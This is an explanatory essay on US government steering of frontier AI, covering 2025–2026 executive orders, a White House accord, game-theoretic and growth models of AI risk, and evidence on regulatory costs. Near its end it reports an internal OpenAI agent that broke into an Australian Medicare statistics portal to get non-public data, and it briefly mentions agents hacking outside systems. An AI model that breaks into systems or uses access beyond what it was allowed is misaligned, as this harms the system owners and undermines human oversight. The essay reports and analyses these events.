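# How large a role government should take in frontier AI, and whether it has the capacity to play it

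## What the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. These models can do many kinds of work, such as drafting contracts, writing software and looking for weak points in computer networks. Governments are deciding how far to leave this technology to the firms that build it. In the United States, home to many of those firms, the options range from near-complete reliance on the market to government approval of each new model, public funding, or partial public ownership of the companies.

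The frontier moves quickly, so a law about frontier models needs a test for which models count. The United States has a narrow one. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack and cyberdefense abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, then decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its ability to help someone design a virus, would fall outside that definition unless it was also good at hacking.

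OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories are a fair list of the American companies that make frontier AI, though Nvidia belongs there mainly because it sells the chips that much of the industry depends on. Chinese companies also build frontier models.

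Training such a model and running it for millions of users takes very large numbers of these chips, housed in data centers. Companies now plan single campuses that draw a gigawatt of power or more. At full load, a one-gigawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 800,000 average American homes. Almost all the money for this is private. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an estimate that private firms invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a public-private program that gives academic researchers computing time. But to get the land, grid connection and permits for a campus of that size, a company depends on public bodies and on utilities that public bodies regulate.

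### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether government should steer frontier AI at all, that is, act to change what AI is built, how fast or for whom, beyond punishing harm after the fact. A court that awards damages to the victim of a faulty product is not steering in this sense, but a government is steering if it requires a company to get a licence from a public body before releasing a model, or even training it. Subsidies also count, since steering can speed a technology up as well as slow it down, and some of the people who object most to licensing are happy with subsidies.

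The other question is whether government could do the job competently. Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its decisions on time and at reasonable cost. The journalist Ezra Klein, co-author of *Abundance*, gave an example in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025). San Francisco obtained $1.7 million to put one public toilet in a park that already had a water connection. When Klein traced the cost, he found seven to nine agencies, several rounds of public comment, and separate rules for the grant, the procurement and the bidding. Voters had not asked for this process, and no official had both the power and the will to cut it back.

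One can support giving a federal agency a task in AI policy and still doubt that it has the staff to do it. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had lost about a third of its workforce, or about 1,000 people, to budget cuts by May 2026, and that a 75-day shutdown of its parent department then put the remaining staff on furlough. They also report a plan to fill more than 300 posts. Three weeks later, in the June order, Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue new directives on federal cyberdefense and to help bring AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

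The answers to the two questions are independent. A voter may believe that no company should release a model able to break into hospital networks until a public body has tested it, and also that a power line should not wait ten years for approval. These beliefs are compatible because the first concerns what a model can do and the second concerns how long an agency takes to approve a structure. Another voter might want neither strict safety rules nor fast permits, because he thinks that existing law already covers harmful software and that the county should take as long as it likes to review a data center next to his farm.

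Someone who thinks government does most things badly has reason to expect a badly run licensing office, and may oppose licensing on that ground alone. That argument is about what existing agencies should attempt. It leaves open whether government steering of AI would be worthwhile if a competent agency did it, and people who take the same position on a bill often disagree on that question.

### Who wants what

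Frazier and Rozenshtein describe an older split between "doomers", who lobbied for the government or some third party to test models before release, and "accelerationists", who wanted the government to hold back until evidence showed that existing law was failing. Both camps assumed that testing and speed conflicted. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May 2026 that this assumption was breaking down. The positions people now take are better sorted into four groups.

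Supporters of active steering want binding public oversight of frontier developers but disagree about its form. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 they told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, would require a "kill switch" that a human can operate.

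Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, liability, disclosure and voluntary standards instead of prior approval. It still involves rules, though opponents often treat it as having none. House Speaker Mike Johnson takes this side, arguing that Congress should not smother American innovation. Londono (2026) also takes this side in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and favors legislation as long as it addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

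A third group wants the government to clear the way for power plants and data centers and to examine the models inside them much more closely. Frazier and Rozenshtein come close to this view. They count stalled infrastructure projects as a threat to American AI, and they want the president to survey frontier developers every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defense. The survey would include models that a company uses only internally and has never announced. They also propose research money, more staff for CISA, and voluntary agreements among developers on when to withhold a model. These measures stop well short of licensing, and some in the group would go further.

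Other people oppose the data center build-out itself. Many of them object to what a data center may do to their electricity bills, water or view, rather than to the AI models. Some want a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building such projects. This camp has no single program, and many of its members have no position on AI safety. Their opposition has still slowed, stalled or stopped numerous projects, and Frazier and Rozenshtein treat the public backlash as a danger to the administration's whole AI policy.

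The June 2026 order, which asks developers to voluntarily show the government their models before release, displeased two of these camps for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary label a fiction and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to extend their control over how companies develop and use AI, including over content. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports both reactions.

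The camps also don't follow party lines very well. The main oversight bills have sponsors from both parties. On the building side, Trump signed a permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The fight over it had deeply divided Democrats, according to Geman (*President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026).

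### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad federal order on the safety of advanced AI, on October 30, 2023. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the Biden approach as a voluntary push for accountability and safety. That is mostly accurate, but the main exception was that companies training the very largest models had to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

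His replacement policy, the AI Action Plan, came on July 23, 2025 (archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the administration wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to look for regulations to repeal, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. But the administration also admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it proposed a federal research program on the problem. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, work that included evaluating Chinese models.

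The administration next targeted state AI laws. AI companies have wanted preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Under the July plan, which was fairly mild on this point, the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump went further with an order on a national policy framework for AI. The order appears in the administration's own list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes it as an order on preemption. But a president cannot displace state law by order alone. Congress has to legislate, or an agency has to act under powers that Congress gave it. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a draft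 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By then the White House had begun to move toward oversight, partly because of Mythos, a model that its maker, Anthropic, had called too dangerous for public release. Some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then canceled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order on June 2. Lennett compared the two texts and found that the maximum period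 for government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

Cameron calls the June order a fundamental shift. It changed what the administration was willing to worry about, but it changed the government's legal power much less. Developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", but they may also decline. Under the Federal Register text, the section cannot be read as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but were still keeping it from the public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge what the companies had agreed to show or what the testers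 would look for.

The pressure intensified in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten human existence. Lawmakers cited recent incidents in which AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into outside systems. Several bipartisan efforts followed within a week. Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its recess, and on September 14 Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. In the same post, Trump complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, which puts him in favor of both light regulation and fast construction.

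The administration responded with the accord of September 29. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks on each company, among them reviews by outsiders and supervision by independent board members. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it appears to have no other binding force. Basu considers it formalized self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters that it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In later federal documents, the new term should therefore mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass people.

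Democrats won heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year. Three proposals for regulating frontier developers, including Trahan's Frontier Act, were in circulation by early December, but none is law. A majority in one chamber is enough to hold oversight hearings, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Londono points out that any AI law must also survive the veto of a president who prefers light-touch regulation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

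## Deciding whether private AI development needs steering

Economists usually start from the presumption that government should leave firms alone. If a company bears all the losses and receives all the gains from what it does, it has good reason to choose well, and it knows its own business better than an official does. Anyone who wants government to steer frontier AI therefore has to show that developers don't bear all the losses or receive all the gains from their work. Opponents can accept this and still object that government would choose worse.

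### Where private incentives go wrong

Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model. The release is worth $5 billion, most of it profit, and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost other people $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the release would leave society worse off on average. But the company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and it still expects to profit from the release. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and limited liability makes this one much larger.

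Markets supply some safety because customers avoid products that embarrass or endanger them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a supply chain in which competing firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates further down the chain. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position.

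The usual free-market answer to harm is a lawsuit. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. A court can examine harm that has happened, whereas a regulator has to predict it. Liability works when the company can afford to pay for the damage. In the $2 trillion case, it works only if the law also requires the company to carry enough insurance, and the insurer would then have to estimate the risk that the regulator could not estimate.

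Competition adds a separate problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose in each round whether to develop safely. A safe company pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe company advances one and a half. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader wins a prize, which the companies split if they tie. A company that cuts safety also risks losing everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the following expected payoffs, with Company A's first, for a race in which a company that cuts safety in every round has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

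| | B develops safely | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| **A cuts safety** | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

If B is careful, A earns 85.1 by cutting safety and 59 by being careful too. If B cuts safety, A earns 47.6 by doing the same and 5.4 by holding back. A should therefore cut safety whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 47.6, although each would have earned 59 if both had been careful.

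The result depends on the 30 percent risk. Below about 13 percent, the two companies do better if both cut safety than if both are careful, so from their own point of view there is no dilemma. Above 51.5 percent, both can stay careful if each trusts the other, and above 92.1 percent a company would be careful whatever its rival did. These thresholds count only the companies' own losses. At a 10 percent risk, two reckless companies earn 4.4 more between them than two careful ones, but if each accident cost the public 50, the public's expected loss would be 10.

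A fine can change the payoffs in the table. At the 30 percent risk, an expected fine of just over 26 removes the gain from betraying a careful rival, but the expected fine must exceed 42 to make caution the better choice against a reckless one. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the actual fine must be twice the expected fine, so even this simple remedy depends on competent inspectors.

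Economists have built larger models of this race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three labs were held to the same limit on the share of computing power used for research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. If only one lab chooses to slow down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

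Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that pace. The model shows how much a common rule would matter if the scenario were right, but provides no evidence that it is. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition in the model reproduces the assumed race.

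Rivals may also be able to restrain each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government involvement. In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and each firm can watch the other and change speed at any time. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, while at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. In Gan's model, labs fix one research share for the whole period and so cannot respond to each other, which explains some of the difference between the two results.

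Two features of the Fudenberg and Koh model make it less reassuring. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race when the risk is still far too high for the public. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide what it has built, because it can gain a long lead before its rival reacts. That gives some support to modest steering, such as the survey of unannounced internal models that Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed.

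Safety research poses another problem because much of it is a public good, which people can use whether or not they paid for it. A published method for detecting deception in a model helps every developer, so each would rather another paid for it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should be willing to spend, starting from the values governments already use to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At those values, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States, is justified even if future generations are ignored. The estimate depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which is much less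 certain than the value of a life.

The remaining argument for steering concerns what companies invent. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, start with the fact that a competitive firm picks the most productive technology available, whatever that does to wages. This would be the right choice if government could redistribute income without waste, because society could produce as much as possible and then compensate the losers. In practice, transfers are costly and politically fragile. For example, suppose one invention gives owners 15 and costs workers 5, while another gives each group 4. The first adds more to total output, and with free transfers it could leave both groups better off than the second. But if half of every transfer is lost, owners would have to give up 18, more than they gained, to bring workers up to 4, so the second invention is better. Korinek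 and Stiglitz derive a tax on technology choices that would correct the firm's decision.

In the later version of their model, presented in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is most valuable where safety nets work badly. Its benefit rises at first as machines devalue labor, but past a certain point it declines and redistribution becomes the better policy. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's plainer account for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends lowering taxes on labor and considering effects on workers when awarding public research grants. Ezra Klein's call for a public agenda for AI has a similar motive.

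### Why government might do worse

Friedrich Hayek made famous the objection that millions of firms and customers find out what works by trying, and no office can collect all of that knowledge. The Korinek and Stiglitz model itself shows how easily a well-meaning official could subsidize the wrong thing. An official who wanted higher wages might subsidize inventions that multiply what each worker can do. But if labor and capital are hard to substitute for each other, which they consider the more plausible case, the official should favor inventions that make capital more productive, because labor then becomes the scarce input.

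*Distorted Innovation* (2023) suggests part of a reply to Hayek's objection. Antibiotics and dietary supplements are both innovations that reached billions of people, yet few would call them equally valuable. Sales are therefore a poor guide to social worth, and a government can correct for benefits or harms that prices omit while leaving the experimenting to firms. Hayek's objection is still strong against officials who want to pick the best model design or the best use of AI, but it is much weaker against requiring developers to report dangerous test results, because that requirement adds to what people know.

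Critics also expect the industry to capture its regulator. A safety filing that costs $20 million is a small expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up with $30 million. Large companies therefore have a reason to welcome the rule, and they employ most of the people who could help write it. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the 2026 calls for a slowdown warned that intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits.

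Exempting small developers deals with some of this. But companies can also capture a government that does not regulate, as happened in May 2026, when a night of lobbying stopped Trump's signing ceremony. People who worry about capture usually want more competitors at the frontier, but in Gan's model each additional lab makes every lab race harder. Someone who accepts both arguments has to decide whether capture or racing is the worse danger, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

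Rules also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. A threshold that made sense for one generation of models can restrict harmless ones a few years later, and by then some consultants and officials make a living from it. But waiting is also risky, because the chance to govern may pass. *Radical Optionality* describes this dilemma. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, so that it needs a new vote to continue. This protects against inertia, but it also gives companies a fixed date by which to organize against a rule that still works.

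Many libertarians think the most serious objection to steering is that a state with command over AI is itself dangerous. It could use the technology to watch critics or manage what people read, even without owning a model, because an official who can refuse a licence can hint at the favors that would secure one. Adam Thierer's warning about the June 2026 order was partly about control over content. Supporters of oversight fairly reply that a handful of executives with the same technology would also hold great power, and that voters cannot remove them. But this doesn't justify giving officials wide discretion. The objection is strongest against state ownership and case-by-case approval, and weakest against published rules that a court can enforce equally on every company.

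### When learning about harm justifies delay

Even a wise and honest government would need to know how fast to go. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting. Every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, a disaster in the model's terms. The damage would be proportional to the technology's power, and some sectors could not switch back. Schools that come to depend on language models, for example, may be unable to withdraw them even if the models clearly harm learning. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

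The planner wants the most output net of damage and has no special dislike of risk. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

New − Old > p × a × s × [ Old / (r − g) + (d − 1) × New / (r − G) ]

New and Old are the productivity of the two technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains today by switching. On the right, p is the current belief that a disaster is coming, a is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and s is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what a stuck sector would lose from then on. Its first term is the old technology's output, and its second is the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output, where d is damage as a multiple of output. The planner discounts the future at rate r, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g and G.

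Acemoglu and Lensman test this with a 20 percent initial belief that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. They find that adoption should be slow at first and then accelerate. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

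A better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth increases the weight on lasting damage in the last term of the formula. With a discount rate of 4 percent, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 percent cuts r − G from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, so that weight rises sevenfold. A short delay also gives up little compared with the technology's later value. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

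Private firms follow the same formula but count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt AI too early and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For instance, a social media platform might profit from pervasive disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. A single tax on AI use would delay adoption in every sector but could not change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning AI in the most dangerous sectors, while leaving firms in other sectors free to choose, can improve on leaving all firms alone. Their ideal tax also answers, in theory, the complaint that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. In their example, the tax shrinks toward zero as years pass without harm, although in the fast-growth case it at first falls by only about 0.2 percent a year.

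The long delays depend heavily on how quickly society learns. If a coming disaster would become apparent within five years on average, and every other number stays the same, the formula gives full adoption in about 21 years in the slower-growth case. The model also assumes that society learns at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, a ban on use also delays that discovery, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early experiments might then be worthwhile. Their paper is also about adoption across the economy, but a lab can train a dangerous model before any other sector has adopted it, so the case for gradual adoption does not directly apply to a limit on training.

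### How much risk faster growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent for each year that society uses it, and each year also brings a fixed probability that everyone dies. Society chooses when to stop. The best stopping point satisfies

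v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so v is now about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, g/δ is 10, so society should keep using the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

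How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, the speed at which extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. Jones's results for a 1 percent yearly risk are:

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
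|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. With γ at 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a 57 percent increase is enough. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v's starting value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

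A second version of the model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment of adoption. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for permanent 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent even for infinite consumption, because well-being is already fairly near its ceiling. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Both living longer and avoiding extinction give people more years of life, and extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do.

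The same formula implies that people who accept the same facts will still disagree. With γ at 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk, the average American would want a few years of AI growth. An American who consumes twice the average would want none, because they already value a year of life at 13 times consumption. Poorer people and countries have reason to accept more risk.

Jones's planner weighs all the deaths and economic gains that AI could cause. A developer's shareholders lose no more than their company in a catastrophe and collect only part of the growth, so they might accept either more or less risk than the planner would. Jones also notes that his model omits safety research. If such research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until it does. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and people who think extinction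 is worse would set stricter limits.

### The inputs nobody can measure

All these models need a probability of catastrophe, and no available estimate deserves much trust. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate from a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Gan used 75 percent, with 25 percent as a lower case. Jones calls his own values "completely made up". In his simplest model, the best choice switches from using AI for years to never using it at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, and there is no record of past extinctions that could show whether the risk is 1 percent or 2 percent.

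Economists can estimate the curvature of utility from how people save and buy insurance, but those choices involve modest changes in income, and no one has observed people making choices about a 55-fold increase. No one knows either what share of industries could give up AI after a disaster, how much each month of safety research reduces the danger, or whether there would be any warning before a disaster. The costs of rules are easier to observe, and researchers have measured some of them.

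Some policies depend on these unknowns more than others. A limit on research speed gives up large benefits if the risk is small, so its supporters need a fairly confident estimate of the danger. Mandatory disclosure gives up much less and would supply some of the missing evidence. Public funding for safety research is also easier to defend under uncertainty, provided the research works. The models therefore support some steering more firmly than they support any particular limit on research speed.

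### Reforming institutions without betting on superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between racing ahead and holding back. They sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organizational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. Others recognize the bottlenecks but want to preserve existing professions and procedures. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and they find few others who do.

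Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast expects AI to cure nearly every disease soon, and a skeptic replies that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They agree with the skeptic that trials are slow, but ask how to speed up drug testing, perhaps by doing more of it in simulation. They also criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They treat alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend, as one of several defenses against AI risk. They want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand AI misuse and failures, which they call the most neglected defense.

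This is an argument for steering institutions more than developers. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controls on a few companies will be enough. They also doubt forecasts of runaway progress in which AI improves itself. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The results apply only to the agents tested at that time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

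Their position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay underrates how much superintelligent AI could change. The dispute matters most for harms that can happen before institutions adopt AI. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI model, which delays both the benefits and the mistakes, but an attacker can use a model against the hospital's network in the meantime. Resilience helps against such attacks only if the hospital's defenses improve as fast as the models do.

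## Estimating what rules cost and what their absence costs

To price a rule for frontier AI, one has to compare the world with the rule to the world without it. Developers already test their models and write safety reports, so a rule that merely requires this work costs them little and also achieves little. Only the changes that the rule causes belong in the calculation:

Net cost = paperwork + (months of delay × value of a month) + lost innovation − (fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm)

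The cost of paperwork is the easiest to estimate because it is mostly salaries and fees. Lost innovation is much harder to estimate, since nobody can count products that companies never made. Economists have tried to do so in other industries, usually by comparing companies that a rule barely covers with companies it barely exempts, or by comparing a market before and after the rule.

### What rules cost in other industries

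French labor law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then fund a works council with at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, finds that the share of firms with patents drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the paper also examines what happened when a firm's export markets grew. Higher demand normally leads to more patents, but it had much less effect on firms just short of 50 employees, which seem to have avoided growing.

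Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The innovation estimate is rough. When they allowed for statistical error in the size of the implicit tax, the middle half of the estimated losses ran from about 1 to 10 percent. They also find that the loss is confined to minor inventions, with no significant effect on the most frequently cited tenth of patents.

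Frontier developers are far above any threshold of this kind. The French obligations also grow with the firm, which is why they discourage growth. An audit that costs the same whether a model earns $1 billion or $10 billion does not reduce the reward for making a better model. The French result is more relevant to second-tier AI companies if a law applies only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, because some might stay below the threshold.

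The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law kept out useful apps along with useless ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

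Critics reply that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in the same months. Apple had always removed such apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect. Google's clear-out could therefore explain much of the exit. The fall in new apps is harder to explain this way because it was about as large on Apple's store. But the law covered developers worldwide who handled Europeans' data, which left almost no unaffected apps for comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey did not include developers who had already left the business.

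These findings come from a market with hundreds of thousands of cheap new products a year, whereas only a handful of companies can afford to develop a frontier model. If a rule meant for those companies also applies to the many small firms that build products on their models, a similar loss is more likely among the small firms.

Nuclear power is more like frontier AI, with a few large companies, very expensive projects and, if AI were licensed, government approval before operation. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and many people blame safety regulation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea. This shows that reactor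 costs need not keep rising, but South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly, so the difference cannot be attributed to regulation alone.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) rejected that study's conclusions, partly because its cost measure leaves out interest paid during construction. The omission matters because delay adds interest. A builder who has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent pays another $800 million for each year of waiting, even if the regulator requires no design changes.

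In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced the rise in American reactor construction costs to particular parts of the work. "Soft" costs such as supervising labor made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Some of the extra supervision was also a response to regulation. Regulation probably made American reactors more expensive, but no one has established by how much.

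### What weak oversight cost in 2026

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. The direct harm was mainly to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, which had to investigate the intrusion and secure the system.

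The Australian government learned of the breach late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not notify Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator found out nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help develop a better way for developers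 and governments to handle such incidents.

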